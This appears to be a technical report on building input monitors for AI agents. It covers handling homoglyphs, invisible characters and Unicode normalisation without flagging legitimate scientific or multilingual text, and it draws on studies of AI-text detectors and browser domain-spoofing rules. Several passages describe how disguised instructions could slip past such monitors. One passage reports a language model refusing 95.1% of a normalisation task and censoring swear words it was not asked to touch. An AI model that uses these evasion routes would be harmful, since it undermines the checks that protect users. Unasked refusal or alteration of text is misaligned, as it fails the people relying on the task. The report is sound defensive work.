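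A formula may need two look-alike letters. In physics, a wave's frequency is its speed divided by its wavelength, or ν = v/λ, where ν is a Greek nu and v is a Latin letter. The draft describes the two as not very distinct in common italic fonts and recommends a rounded v for mathematics. Unicode's confusables table maps nu to v, so comparing skeletons alone would not distinguish the symbol for frequency from the symbol for speed.

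Some Greek letters have variant shapes that matter only to scientists. Phi can be loopy, φ, or straight, ϕ. In Greek prose the difference is a matter of font design, but a mathematical paper may use both as separate symbols. Mathematicians avoid some lookalike pairs, such as capital Alpha and capital A. Even mathematical fonts don't distinguish these two, and authors normally use Alpha only where the context prevents confusion.

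Punctuation also produces look-alike pairs. The minus sign (U+2212) is longer than the keyboard hyphen, and Beeton and colleagues prefer it for subtraction and negative numbers. The confusables table treats it as a look-alike of the hyphen, so a monitor that flagged every character the table maps to a different one would flag "−5 °C". Physicists write quantum states with angle brackets. An older pair of these brackets is canonically equivalent to Chinese and Japanese punctuation, so NFC normalization may leave an old physics file with East Asian brackets that its author never typed.

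Whole words can be look-alikes too. Many Serbs read and write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin. The word for "egg" is јаје in Cyrillic and jaje in Latin. Each Cyrillic letter looks like the Latin letter that replaces it, so the two spellings are whole-script confusables under Unicode's definition. An egg recipe printed in both alphabets would contain both spellings with no intent to deceive.

Phonetic transcription has a similar problem within one script. The phonetic alphabet writes the first sound of "get" as ɡ (U+0261), which most readers cannot tell from the ordinary g. Both letters are Latin, so the script test does not distinguish them, but a rule that searched for look-alikes of English letters would flag ɡ.

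### Invisible characters that change a word

Most Persian letters join to their neighbours. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) is an invisible character that keeps two of them apart, and it can change a word's meaning. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, نامهای means "names", but adding a non-joiner after the heh (ه) gives نامه‌ای, which means "a letter" (as in correspondence).

Both words use a single script, but only the first is at level 2. The second is at level 6 because the Consortium removed the joining characters from the permitted list in Unicode 15.0. The skeleton comparison instead misses the difference between the words. It drops the non-joiner, so both have the same skeleton, even though a Persian reader sees a gap in one of them.

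Malayalam, a language of southern India, also needs the non-joiner. In the word for "eyewitness", it prevents two consonants from merging into a combined shape, and the spelling without it is wrong. Sinhala needs the zero-width joiner (U+200D), which makes letters combine. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Sinhala name for "Sri Lanka" is still legible without its space, but removing its joiner breaks up the first syllable and makes the result unacceptable.

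A program can allow these characters only in certain positions. The Consortium's rules allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise join, as in the Persian word. In South Asian scripts, either character may follow a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. In that position, a non-joiner must have another letter after it, and a joiner must not have a vowel sign directly after it.

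These rules are quick to run and would clear all the words above, but they are not exact. Tamil needs a joining character in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without it. The rules also cover only letters, while many emoji contain a joiner. The emoji for a woman scientist is a woman, a joiner and a microscope. A monitor that applied the rules to ordinary messages would need a separate list for emoji.

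Hebrew and Arabic text may contain invisible direction marks, which help to place numbers and Latin words correctly in right-to-left text. For the display name in an email address, the Unicode Consortium permits three simple marks of this type but forbids the stronger controls, whose effect can continue beyond the name. The same rule allows no more than four accents in a row and forbids using the same accent twice in a row. These limits allow for languages that stack accents but exclude stacks tall enough to overlap neighbouring lines.

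Mathematical text can also contain invisible characters. Unicode provides an invisible multiplication sign so that software can interpret mc² as m times c². Other invisible characters mark a function applied to its argument, a comma between two indices, and the addition implied in 3½. Beeton and colleagues describe these characters as optional and not intended for exchange with programs that do not handle mathematics. Agents still encounter them because LaTeXML, which the preprint server arXiv uses to turn papers into web pages, inserts invisible multiplication signs automatically.

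Attackers can use variation selectors against AI applications, but these characters also have legitimate uses in formulas. For example, adding one after the empty-set sign ∅ selects a narrower shape like a slashed zero. The draft lists 25 such combinations for mathematics. Unicode publishes the full set of valid combinations for all kinds of text and reserves the rest. A monitor can therefore check whether each variation selector and the character before it form a listed combination, instead of treating every selector as suspicious.

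### How much of this text a monitor will meet

The current edition of *Unicode Support for Mathematics* (Beeton, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,322 characters with the Math property, which Unicode gives to characters used mainly or only in mathematical notation. The 2017 edition counted 2,310, so a monitor's copy of the list would not go out of date quickly. A monitor's false alarms depend on how often people use these characters, which the counts don't measure.

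Whether scientific text looks like obfuscation depends heavily on the file format. Authors who write papers in TeX, a typesetting language, type \alpha for α, so the source file of a paper full of mathematics can be entirely ASCII. Authors who use MathML, the markup for formulas on web pages, are supposed to enter the styled letters directly. The web version of a paper could therefore set off hundreds of alarms when an agent reads it, even if the TeX source sets off none. Web pages usually lower the 2 in H₂O with formatting, though, so a program that extracts only the text will produce H2O.

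Some word processors replace <= with ≤ as the user types, or turn a typed \alpha into the Greek letter α, so the person who sent the file may not know that it contains unusual characters.

The zero-width non-joiner is common in Persian prose because standard spelling puts it after a prefix that many present-tense verbs carry, as in می‌روم ("I go"). A monitor that blocked it would stop most longer Persian documents. The Unicode Consortium describes this character and the zero-width joiner as "quite rare in practice", but it is discussing the cost of checking identifiers.

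Software can use the Math property to guess which parts of a document are formulas, and the 2025 draft describes rules for this. A string without spaces generally counts as mathematics if it contains at least one unambiguous mathematical character. A pair of ASCII letters counts if it is not on a list of common two-letter words. Beeton and colleagues caution that such rules are not foolproof. They designed the rules for word processors, where a wrong guess puts a few letters in italics and the user can correct it. If a monitor relaxed its checks around every apparent formula, nobody would be there to correct a wrong guess, and a disguised instruction could get through. Relaxing the checks this way would also not help the monitor handle NF-κB, because neither κ nor an ordinary hyphen has the Math property.

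## What is lost when a monitor converts text to plain letters first?

A monitor can convert text to plain letters and look for instructions in the result, instead of judging the unusual characters themselves. The usual advice is to apply NFKC normalisation first and then replace the remaining look-alikes with plain letters. According to the documentation of translit, a software library that converts text between scripts, filters do this before comparing text with a list of phrases because an attacker controls how a string is encoded as well as which letters it contains.

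Converting text to plain letters first works well on disguised English, but it also changes legitimate text. How much that matters depends largely on whether the agent receives the converted text or only the monitor does.

### What NFKC does to an exponent, a subscript and a styled letter

The table shows how NFKC changes some ordinary expressions.

| Original | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
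| 10⁵ | 105 | A hundred thousand becomes a hundred and five |
| H₂O | H2O | None for most readers |
| log₂8 | log28 | The base of the logarithm joins the number |
| T ∈ 𝔗 | T ∈ T | A set that belongs to a collection now belongs to itself |
| 1½ | 11⁄2 | One and a half becomes eleven halves |

An agent that received "10⁵ volts" as "105 volts" would have the voltage wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand, and nothing in the text would reveal the mistake. The damage is hard to predict from the type of character, since H₂O is still clear when its subscript becomes a plain 2, but log₂8 becomes "log28", which reads as the logarithm of 28.

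Unicode Standard Annex 15, which defines the normalisation forms, warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" because it may remove distinctions that matter to the meaning. The annex compares NFKC to lower-casing, which helps a search program find a word regardless of capitalisation but also turns "Polish" into "polish".

The Unicode Consortium considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers, and recommends NFC for general text. NFC would leave every entry in the table's first column unchanged. Moe and Roald (2026) conclude in *Stringalign* that NFC probably also suits most research comparing computer transcriptions with correct ones, because it does not alter a text's appearance.

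### Why NFKC leaves Cyrillic а alone

NFKC replaces a character only where Unicode records it as another form of the same character. It converts a superscript 5 to a plain 5 but leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, because Unicode treats that as a separate letter from the Latin a.

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found that normalisation did little to restore disguised words. They took 28,746 English tweets, replaced some words with disguised spellings that people had used in real tweets, and tried several ways of restoring the originals. On their scale of similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, the disguised tweets scored 0.64 before any treatment and 0.62 after NFKD, which makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents separate from their letters. The slight fall may come from changes to characters that were already in the original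 tweets.

A monitor therefore needs folding as well, usually with some version of Unicode's confusables table. But NFKC goes by what a character means and the table by what it looks like, and paultendo found 31 characters for which they give different Latin letters or digits:

- The long s (ſ), which printers used in the eighteenth century, becomes s under NFKC and f under the table.
- Sixteen variants of the capital I become I under NFKC and a lower-case l under the table. They include the italic 𝐼 that physicists use for electric current.
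- Seven styled zeros become 0 under NFKC and the letter O under the table.
- Seven styled ones become 1 under NFKC and l under the table.

The order of the two steps can therefore change the result. Applying NFKC first turns "ſteve" into "steve", but applying the table first turns it into "fteve". Order makes no difference to the other thirty characters if a program applies the whole table, because the table also maps the ordinary I and 1 to l, and the ordinary 0 to O. Order does matter for them if the program leaves ordinary letters and digits alone. Translit leaves digits alone because changing them would corrupt version numbers and quantities.

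At first paultendo treated the 31 entries as useless, assuming that NFKC would normally run before the table was applied. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo later surveyed eleven systems and found that none of them made NFKC part of the look-up. Some had adjusted the table instead. For example, the chat server Ergo drops the rule that turns m into rn because it caused too many false positives.

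The Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026) includes a report of the conflict, dated 22 February, with a request for a note in the security standard. The report describes the existing mappings as correct visual assessments. The page collects public comments, so the report's inclusion does not mean that the Consortium agrees.

### What folding does to honest text

Translit has a ready-made pipeline for filters that screen text for language models. It applies NFKC normalization, removes accents, folds look-alike characters, converts capitals to lower case and strips invisible characters, among other steps. In the documentation's example, it turns Москва, the Russian name for Moscow, into "mocĸвa".

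Five of the six letters in Москва change. The М, о, с and а become Latin letters, with the first in lower case. The к becomes ĸ, a letter once used to write Greenlandic, because that is the Latin character it most resembles. The в stays Cyrillic. The result is unreadable as Russian or English, and the documentation describes it as garbage.

The original word passes the mixed-script test, but the folded version fails it. A monitor that folds text before checking scripts would flag the name of a capital city because folding had mixed its scripts.

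Other steps in the sequence also lose information. Removing accents turns the Spanish *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus"), so a filter for offensive words could flag a Spanish date of birth. In Russian, the same step turns мой ("my", before a singular noun) into мои ("my", before a plural one).

Some programs delete every character outside ASCII. According to Translit's documentation, Haystack, a toolkit for building search systems around language models, offers this option. Deleting these characters from the Russian for "Hello world" leaves a single space, so a monitor that checked only this version would miss the whole message.

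The library can also romanise text, or spell its sounds in Latin letters. Москва then becomes "Moskva", which a reader can recognise and a search engine can find. But romanisation is a poor way to uncover disguised English, because it converts letters by sound. The Cyrillic с looks like a Latin c but sounds like s, so an English word with a Cyrillic с in place of its c would come out misspelled.

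### Nine detectors and two folding tables

The most detailed test of folding comes from research on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections of English texts, RAID and DetectRL (*Attacking Only Half the Data*, 2026). They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary human writing, then altered human and machine texts in the same ways. Most earlier studies had altered only one of the two.

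Invisible characters can make detectors of machine-written text fail, which is a reason to remove them before checking the text. After RAID inserted zero-width characters into its human-written texts, one detector flagged 98% of them as machine-written. In DetectRL, two detectors flagged all 1,440 human-written texts, while others stopped flagging anything, including the machine-written texts they had previously caught.

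Shill and Nandi then cleaned the texts by removing zero-width characters, folding look-alikes and applying NFKC. The detector that had flagged 98% of the human texts went back to flagging 1%. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters already in the originals, so a small share of ordinary English documents contains characters that NFKC rewrites.

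For folding, the researchers compared Unicode's full list of 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters with their own list of 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek, made to match the substitutions in RAID. The next table shows what share of their normal detection rate the nine detectors recovered, given as a range, and how many of them wrongly flagged more unaltered human text after cleaning.

| Cleaning method | Invisible characters | Look-alikes | Extra spaces | Detectors with more false accusations |
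|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47-pair table | 100% | 86–104% | 0–92% | 0 of 9 |
| Full Unicode table | 100–102% | 80–105% | 92–101% | 4 of 9 |
| 47-pair table, repeated spaces reduced to one | 99–100% | 86–103% | 90–100% | 1 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi conclude that a larger table is worse. They attribute this to the full table mapping many characters to the same letter, so that a look-alike of capital I, for example, becomes a lower-case l. The full table also rewrote 330 of 2,160 unaltered RAID documents (15.3%), while the small table rewrote 60 (2.8%).

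The paper weighs this drawback against the full table's wider coverage: the full table undid 98.0% of the substitutions and the small one 61.8%. But those figures come from DetectRL, while the recovery rates and false accusations appear to come from RAID. In RAID the full table undid 99.9% and the small one 99.3%, so the full table had almost no advantage there to offset its drawback. The small table did worse in DetectRL because the attacks used substitutions that its makers had not planned for.

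Comparing four detectors with none is not quite fair, because the full-table method probably also reduced repeated spaces to one. It restored texts with extra spaces, which the small table alone did not. The fairer comparison is with the last row of the table, four detectors against one. The count also does not show how much any detector's false accusations rose. The full table still generally restored detection. On look-alikes, it did slightly better than the small table for three detectors, equally well for two and worse for four, with the largest drop from 94% to 81%.

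Even so, the full table gained almost nothing in RAID and altered more than five times as many legitimate documents. Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to the expected attacks. That is easier in an experiment, where the researchers know which letters they replaced, than for a monitor that reads text from unknown sources.

A small table also does more damage outside ordinary English. Its 47 pairs include the Greek κ and ν, so it would turn NF-κB into "NF-kB" and the wave formula ν = v/λ into v = v/λ. It would turn Москва into "Mocквa", which mixes scripts just as translit's version does. Both collections are entirely in English, so the experiment could not measure this damage.

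The false-accusation results may not carry over to input monitors, because these detectors judge authorship rather than whether text is safe for an agent to read. Many of the detectors score text by how predictable each word is to a language model, so a single odd letter can shift the score even when the meaning is plain. A monitor that searches for instructions may react less, or differently, to the same change. The counts of altered documents apply to any program that uses the tables.

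### Training on disguised text, then normalising at use

A developer who trains a classifier has to decide whether to normalise the training examples too. A second study from October 2026 found against doing so, although consistency seems to call for it. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another AI-text detector on about 1.5 million texts, some of them disguised, and varied whether they normalised the text in training, in use, or both. The table shows how much machine-written text their main design caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human text.

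| Training text | Text in use | Machine-written text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% |

Normalising the training data removed the examples from which the detector could have learned about disguises. RAID contains each article in several altered versions, and normalisation turned some of these back into exact copies of the original. The training procedure then discarded the copies. Of 1,892 sampled texts, 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%.

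Normalising the text that the detector checked helped almost only against two kinds of disguise, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. A detector trained on normalised text but run on raw text caught 11.05% of the machine-written texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. The detector caught 96.98% of both, the same as for undisguised text, when it was trained on raw text and run on normalised text. Normalising the checked text made almost no difference on two other collections, which contain no such disguises.

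Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, but when they trained one design three times from different random starting points, the results varied by more than ten percentage points. The best version's two-point lead over the fully normalised one could therefore be chance, although a second design, which added measurements of writing style, showed a seven-point lead in the same direction. The evidence is stronger that a detector trained without disguised text does badly when it is given such text without normalisation.

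This suggests keeping disguised examples in a monitor's training data even if the finished system will normalise its input. The study used only English, so it does not establish that such normalisation is safe in other languages, and the researchers call the transfer to other scripts an open question. Their procedure strips accents and removes every invisible format character, including the non-joiner that Persian spelling requires.

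### Asking a language model to restore the text

Any fixed table will miss some characters and wrongly convert others. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to work out which letter belongs in a word. Cooper and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024. In the direct method, the model received a disguised tweet with a few worked examples and selected which characters to replace. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model then filled in the blanks.

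| Method | Similarity to the original tweets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 |
| Unidecode, a fixed conversion table | 0.78 |
| No treatment | 0.64 |

Other software could also use the restored text. On 700 real tweets, four hate speech classifiers did almost as well with GPT-4o-mini's direct versions as with versions people had corrected by hand.

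But the models sometimes changed more than the disguised letters. Both censored swear words without being asked. In one tweet, Llama replaced most of a swear word with asterisks, though only one of its characters was a look-alike. Llama also refused some requests. With one set of five worked examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets in a trial of 1,000. High refusal rates usually occurred when the worked examples contained offensive language.

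If a model tidied up a suspicious command while converting it, the monitor would lose its evidence, just as a hate speech filter does if the converter tones down an insult. The model also has to read the hostile text, so an instruction hidden there could influence it as well as the agent. Converting text with a model is slower than using a look-up table.

Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the task is still a poor fit for multilingual text because the direct method asks the model to replace all non-Latin characters. That is sensible for an English tweet with a few Cyrillic letters, but a Russian tweet would need the opposite instruction. The indirect method would turn the Russian tweet into a row of blanks.

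### Converting a copy and keeping the original

Most of this damage matters only if the converted text replaces the original. A monitor can instead convert a copy, search it for disguised instructions and discard it. If it finds none, the agent receives the original text unchanged. The monitor's copy may contain "105 volts" or "mocĸвa", but the agent still reads "10⁵ volts" and "Москва".

The Unicode Consortium states that its skeletons are not intended for display. It describes them as "similar to a hashcode", a value that a program computes only to compare one piece of data with another. Translit's documentation likewise recommends using its folded text for matching, and never for rewriting what the model will read. Current models handle Russian in its own alphabet better than in any romanised form.

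Keeping the original also avoids a security problem. A disguised instruction may be too garbled for the agent to understand. If the monitor converts the text, fails to recognise the instruction and passes on the converted version, the agent receives the attacker's instruction in plain English.

The monitor has to convert its list of suspicious phrases in the same way as the text. Unicode's full table of confusable characters turns m into rn, so "email" becomes "ernail" in the converted text, and a search for the ordinary spelling would miss it. Conversion can also change a text's length, as when ½ becomes three characters, so the monitor needs a record of which original characters produced each part of the copy to locate a match in the original.

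A monitor may need more than one converted copy of the text, because NFKC and the confusables table disagree. One copy could use NFKC alone, which would recover an English sentence written in mathematical letters without changing any Greek or Cyrillic. Another could be a skeleton, which is text folded with the confusables table, to catch substituted letters. The NFKC copy is easier to store because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that later versions will give the same result for characters already assigned. It makes no such guarantee for skeletons.

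Converting a separate copy leaves the agent's text unchanged but does not prevent false alarms. A rule that searched the converted copy for "cop" would still flag the Russian сор. Long phrases are safer to search for, since a whole English command is very unlikely to appear by chance in converted Russian. A classifier needs the original as well as the copy, because a converted Russian page may not resemble anything in the classifier's training data.

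## How do browsers decide whether to show a domain name in its own script?

Web browsers face a decision similar to a monitor's when a domain name contains characters outside basic Latin. Showing the name as written may help an impostor, but hiding it makes a legitimate address unreadable. When a browser flags an internationalised domain name (IDN) as suspicious, it displays the name in Punycode, an ASCII form that starts with xn--. For example, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at.

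Every IDN has a Punycode form, because the servers that look up domain names work with ASCII. The conversion first copies the ASCII characters of "öbb", which are "bb", and then encodes the ö and its position as a single number. The letter ö is code point 246, which is 118 after 128, the first code point beyond ASCII. Each of the 118 code points before ö could have gone in any of three places around the two b's. The ö goes in the first place, numbered 0, so the result is 118 × 3 + 0 = 354, which Punycode writes as "eka". Software can reverse the calculation to recover the original name exactly.

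Showing a domain name in Punycode changes only the text in the address bar, and the browser still connects to the same site. In February 2005, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, temporarily displayed all IDNs in Punycode after a report that look-alike names could be used for fraud (Mozilla, 2005). That made every address in Russian or Chinese unreadable, so browser developers began writing rules to show only the deceptive ones in Punycode. There were about 1.4 million IDNs by 2018, roughly 1% of all domains, according to *DSN 2018 Slides* (2018).

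### Chrome's checks, in order

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots, and Chrome judges each label separately. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, published by the open-source project behind the browser, sets out the current policy. Chrome converts the label to Unicode and then shows Punycode if any of these conditions holds:

1. The conversion fails, for instance because the label starts with a combining accent.
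2. A character is outside Unicode's list of characters allowed in identifiers, or is on Chrome's own list of disallowed characters.
3. The label mixes scripts more freely than Unicode's Highly Restrictive level permits.
4. It mixes digits from two number systems.
5. It contains marks that a reader would not see, such as the same accent twice in a row.
6. A character is in an unusual position, such as the Catalan raised dot anywhere except between two l's.
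7. Unicode's test for mixed-script confusables gives a positive result.
8. All the letters belong to one non-Latin script and look like Latin letters, and the domain's ending does not suit that script.
9. The label contains only digits and characters that look like digits.
10. It matches one of several patterns that Chrome treats as dangerous.
11. The name has the same skeleton as a popular domain once Chrome has removed its accents.

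Chrome's script rule is slightly stricter than Unicode's because it allows only unaccented Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. It allows Tシャツ ("T-shirt") but would reject a name that combined Katakana with "café".

The eighth check depends on the domain's ending as well as its letters. Chrome shows the Russian сор, which looks like "cop", in Punycode under .com but in Cyrillic under .ru or the Cyrillic ending .рф. The word москва contains a в, which is not on the list of look-alikes, so it passes this check even under .com.

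Google's engineers added the comparison with popular domains in 2017, in Chromium's *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains*. According to comments in Chromium's *idn spoof checker*, the browser looks up the name's skeleton in a prepared list of skeletons, and the name without its accents in the list of popular domains. This catches googlé.com, which the script rules would accept because é is a Latin letter. Names entirely in ASCII never reach the check, so it doesn't catch ordinary misspellings.

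Chrome also stops a page from loading and shows a full-page warning when the page's domain name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. The user can click "Ignore" to continue. Chrome exempts some names, including sites the user already visits often enough. It makes all the comparisons on the user's device.

This warning can wrongly stop visitors to a company that has registered its name both with and without an accent. According to Chromium, Chrome treats the connection as safe if éxample.com redirects to example.com, so the company can fix the problem without asking Google for an exception.

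### How false positives shaped the rules

Chrome once used the languages in a user's settings to decide which scripts to display in domain names. That protected people who didn't read Cyrillic, but left Russian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian readers exposed to Cyrillic imitations. Since version 51, Chrome has applied the same policy to everyone.

During the code review for that policy, which began in 2015, the Google engineer jungshik switched off Unicode's whole-script test in *Implement a new IDN display policy* because it would have blocked common labels such as the German *bücher* ("books"), the Swedish *färgbolaget* and рф itself. The test flags these words for the same reason as "scope" and "circle".

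The review also counted how many registered names the new policy would hide.

| Ending | IDNs checked | Shown in Punycode |
|---|---|---|
| .com | About 1 million | About 0.2% |
| .xyz | 200,000 | 48 |
| .jp | 25,000 | 3 |
| .рф | About 860,000 | None |

The limit on allowed characters accounted for 94% of the hidden .com names. The policy affected very few names overall, but these figures are not false-positive rates, because the review did not establish which of the hidden names were legitimate.

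Without the whole-script test, browsers could display a lookalike domain in its own script. In a report to Mozilla, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, wvsrk1lx demonstrated a Cyrillic domain that looked identical to apple.com on those two systems. Chrome also displayed the domain in Cyrillic. Google responded in 2017 with a narrower check. Chrome showed Punycode if all the Cyrillic letters in a label belonged to a set of 22 and the domain's ending was ASCII.

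The new check hid about 2,800 more .com names, more than doubling the earlier count of hidden names. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla engineer, asked how many of these were legitimate and how many were demonstrations of the attack, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure. He also expected that many ordinary Russian words could be spelled with only the 22 letters. At the time, the check applied even to .ru, but the current policy exempts .ru, .ua and other endings with many Cyrillic names.

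Before adopting another change in May 2017, the engineer tested it against real names. Tifinagh, a script for the Berber languages of North Africa, has one character that resembles a Latin letter. The simplest remedy was to stop showing any label that combined the two scripts in its own script. In *Block Tifinagh + Latin mix*, jungshik (2017) called this "a bit too broad", but it affected none of about a million names registered under .com, so the engineer adopted it.

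Similar reasoning led Chrome to tighten its general rule on mixing scripts. Until October 2017 it used the Moderately Restrictive level, which allows Latin with one other common script such as Hebrew or Thai. In *Change the script mixing policy to highly restrictive*, Shin (2017), the same engineer, pointed out that the registries for .com, .net and .org and the national registries that offered IDNs already refused such mixtures, except with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The stricter rule would therefore have no practical effect on their customers, and Chrome could drop several special rules for individual scripts.

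Shin had made the case to Mozilla in *IDN script mixing policy*, after reviewing the rules for .com and for Israeli and Indian domains. Mozilla first asked how many names the change would affect. Shin recalled that the number under .com was zero but promised to check again. Registries do not control subdomains, the labels that owners add in front of their registered names. For these, Shin relied on an impression that web pages in the affected languages very rarely mix scripts within a word.

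### Firefox and Safari

For years, Mozilla resisted any rule against whole-script imitations. It said it wanted to protect users from imitation and treat all languages and scripts equally. It also wanted any IDN that worked in one copy of Firefox to work in every other, so that domain owners would know what their customers saw. Its 2012 policy, described in Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, combined a list of trusted domain endings with the Moderately Restrictive rule and left registries to deal with whole-script imitations.

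Gervase Markham, who had shaped that policy, defended it in the discussion that wvsrk1lx started. He argued that if Russians had invented the internet, people who write in Latin letters would object to losing names that happened to resemble Cyrillic ones. Some registries also ensure that a name and its look-alike have the same owner, so hiding the look-alike would penalise an honest business. Critics replied that a browser should protect its users even when a registry is at fault, just as browsers stop trusting companies that issue bad security certificates.

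Firefox has since moved towards Chrome's approach. The report *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules to prevent Address Bar Spoofing* (matt.bugbounty, 2022) concerned the Japanese long-vowel mark ー, which looks like a dash. Mozilla could not ban the mark because ordinary words such as コーヒー ("coffee") need it. Instead, it adopted a rule similar to Chrome's, which allowed the mark within Japanese text but showed Punycode when it was next to Latin letters. sekim (2024) added a whole-script check for Thai.

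Firefox 147 now enforces the Highly Restrictive script combinations, according to Debian's copy of *nsIDNService.cpp*. It also has a check, which a setting can switch on or off, that flags labels whose Cyrillic letters are all on a list of 28. The check skips domains under .ru, .bg and six other endings, as well as those under Cyrillic endings. The file has no code for comparing names with popular domains. It has a check for names that mix simplified and traditional Chinese characters, but Mozilla has disabled it.

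Some of Firefox's rules tie a letter to a country or language. Firefox accepts the Catalan dot only under .cat, the Icelandic letters þ and ð only under .is and .fo (the Faroe Islands), and ə only under Azerbaijan's .az. A Reykjavik company with þ in its name therefore sees its address in readable form under .is but in Punycode under .com. In *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working* (vqrhxw35a), a Mozilla engineer explained that no general rule could catch lookalike names without also breaking legitimate Cyrillic or Turkic ones.

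The list of allowed characters also causes false positives. In *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts*, manishearth reported that Firefox showed Javanese names in Punycode, although PANDI, the Indonesian registry, accepts them. Unicode's classification of little-used scripts therefore affects what people see in their address bars. PANDI objected to that classification for Balinese and Buginese.

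Apple chose a simpler approach for Safari. A 2005 update disallowed, by default, scripts that resemble Latin. Gruber (2005) called this "a good solution" because it still allowed names in Asian languages. WebKit, Safari's engine, still uses that design. In Debian's *URLHelpers.cpp*, the default list of allowed scripts includes Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and Tamil, but not Cyrillic, Greek, Georgian or Bengali. On Apple's systems, WebKit can read the list from a file instead. Separate rules allow modern Russian letters under .рф and certain other Cyrillic endings.

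WebKit also treats a long list of individual characters as look-alikes. The list leaves out the Turkish dotless ı because, according to a comment in the code, Turkish needs it and readers can tell it from i. But the list includes ọ, an ordinary letter in Vietnamese and Yoruba. It also includes the whole Unicode block of phonetic letters, which contains the Azerbaijani ə. Firefox would accept ə under .az, but WebKit's list makes no exception for it there.

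Applying the three sets of rules to ordinary words gives the following results.

| Name | Chrome | Firefox 147 | WebKit's default rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| bücher.de | Own script | Own script | Own script |
| tシャツ.com | Own script | Own script | Own script |
| москва.com | Own script | Own script | Punycode |
| сор.com | Punycode | Punycode if the Cyrillic check is on | Punycode |
| nf-κb.com | Punycode | Punycode | Punycode |

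### How well the policies work

Mozilla told Krebs on Security (2018) that its limits on mixing scripts had "solved almost all IDN spoofing problems". paultendo explains that under such limits, someone imitating a Latin name has to replace every letter, because a single Cyrillic letter among Latin ones would break the rule. Japanese is the main exception, since its names legitimately combine several scripts. The character 口 ("mouth") and the Katakana letter ロ look almost the same in most Japanese fonts, and both can appear in one name.

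*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) found that every browser tested displayed some domain names that imitated well-known sites. The tests covered Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer, plus Chrome on Android and Safari on iOS, in versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. An automated tool ran more than 9,000 test cases without relying on the browsers' source code. The rules did not always become stricter over time, as Chrome had started to show certain imitations again after hiding them. In a separate user study, people still found the imitations that got past the browsers' rules highly deceptive.

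Whether all of these count as failures depends partly on what a browser should hide. Many of the examples the researchers sent to Mozilla used accented Latin letters or the Turkish ı. In the discussion *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, opened by wanggang1107, Mozilla's engineers replied that these letters are legitimate and that banning them would discriminate against valid Turkish words and names. They thought the best practical solution was to compare domains with popular ones, although this would miss imitations of less familiar sites. The researcher who filed the report agreed with their arguments.

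The study measured missed imitations, while Google counted hidden names. Together, the results show a cautious policy that rarely hides a registered name but lets some imitations through. The study predates Firefox's Cyrillic and Thai checks, so its Firefox results do not describe the current version.

### What a monitor can borrow

A monitor can apply the browsers' rules almost unchanged to web and email addresses in a document. It can extract each domain name and compare its skeleton with those of popular sites and sites where the user has accounts. An agent about to open a link or send a payment needs this protection as much as a person does.

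The rules are much less suitable for the text around those addresses. Chrome could tighten its script rule without hiding legitimate names because registries had already refused the mixtures it forbids, but nobody screens ordinary prose for such mixtures. Shin's impression that words in the affected languages rarely mix scripts also depends on what counts as a word. Hebrew attaches short words such as "in" and "the" to whatever follows, so a newspaper may write ב-Google for "at Google". A monitor that splits text at spaces and applies the Highly Restrictive rule would flag this as a single word mixing Hebrew and Latin letters.

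An error rate that is tolerable for addresses can be far too high for documents. Chrome's policy hid 0.2% of .com IDNs. If errors affected the same share of words at random, about 63% of 500-word documents would contain at least one.

Browsers also don't have to handle most scientific notation, because the standard for IDNs turns subscripts and styled mathematical letters into plain characters before a name reaches these checks. WebKit's list of look-alikes includes the minus sign, the ratio sign and fractions such as ½, which hardly anyone needs in a domain name. Applied to other text, the same list would flag negative temperatures in a laboratory report and most dictionary pronunciations.

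Rules about a character's position transfer better to monitors, because a monitor can check neighbouring letters in running text just as a browser does in a domain name. A monitor could accept the Japanese long-vowel mark after Japanese letters and look more closely when it follows Latin ones. But it would have to allow for more uses than a browser does. For example, chemists write blue copper sulphate as CuSO₄·5H₂O, often with the same raised dot that Firefox accepts only between two l's in .cat domains.

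Comparison with popular domains is harder to reproduce for prose. When a reviewer of the Tifinagh change asked whether Chrome should ban more combinations of Latin with other scripts, jungshik answered that the new comparison had made the need "pretty small". Knowing the likely targets lets a browser be more lenient in its other checks. The nearest equivalent for prose is a list of suspicious phrases, but that is harder to make complete than a list of a bank's few domain names, because an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways.

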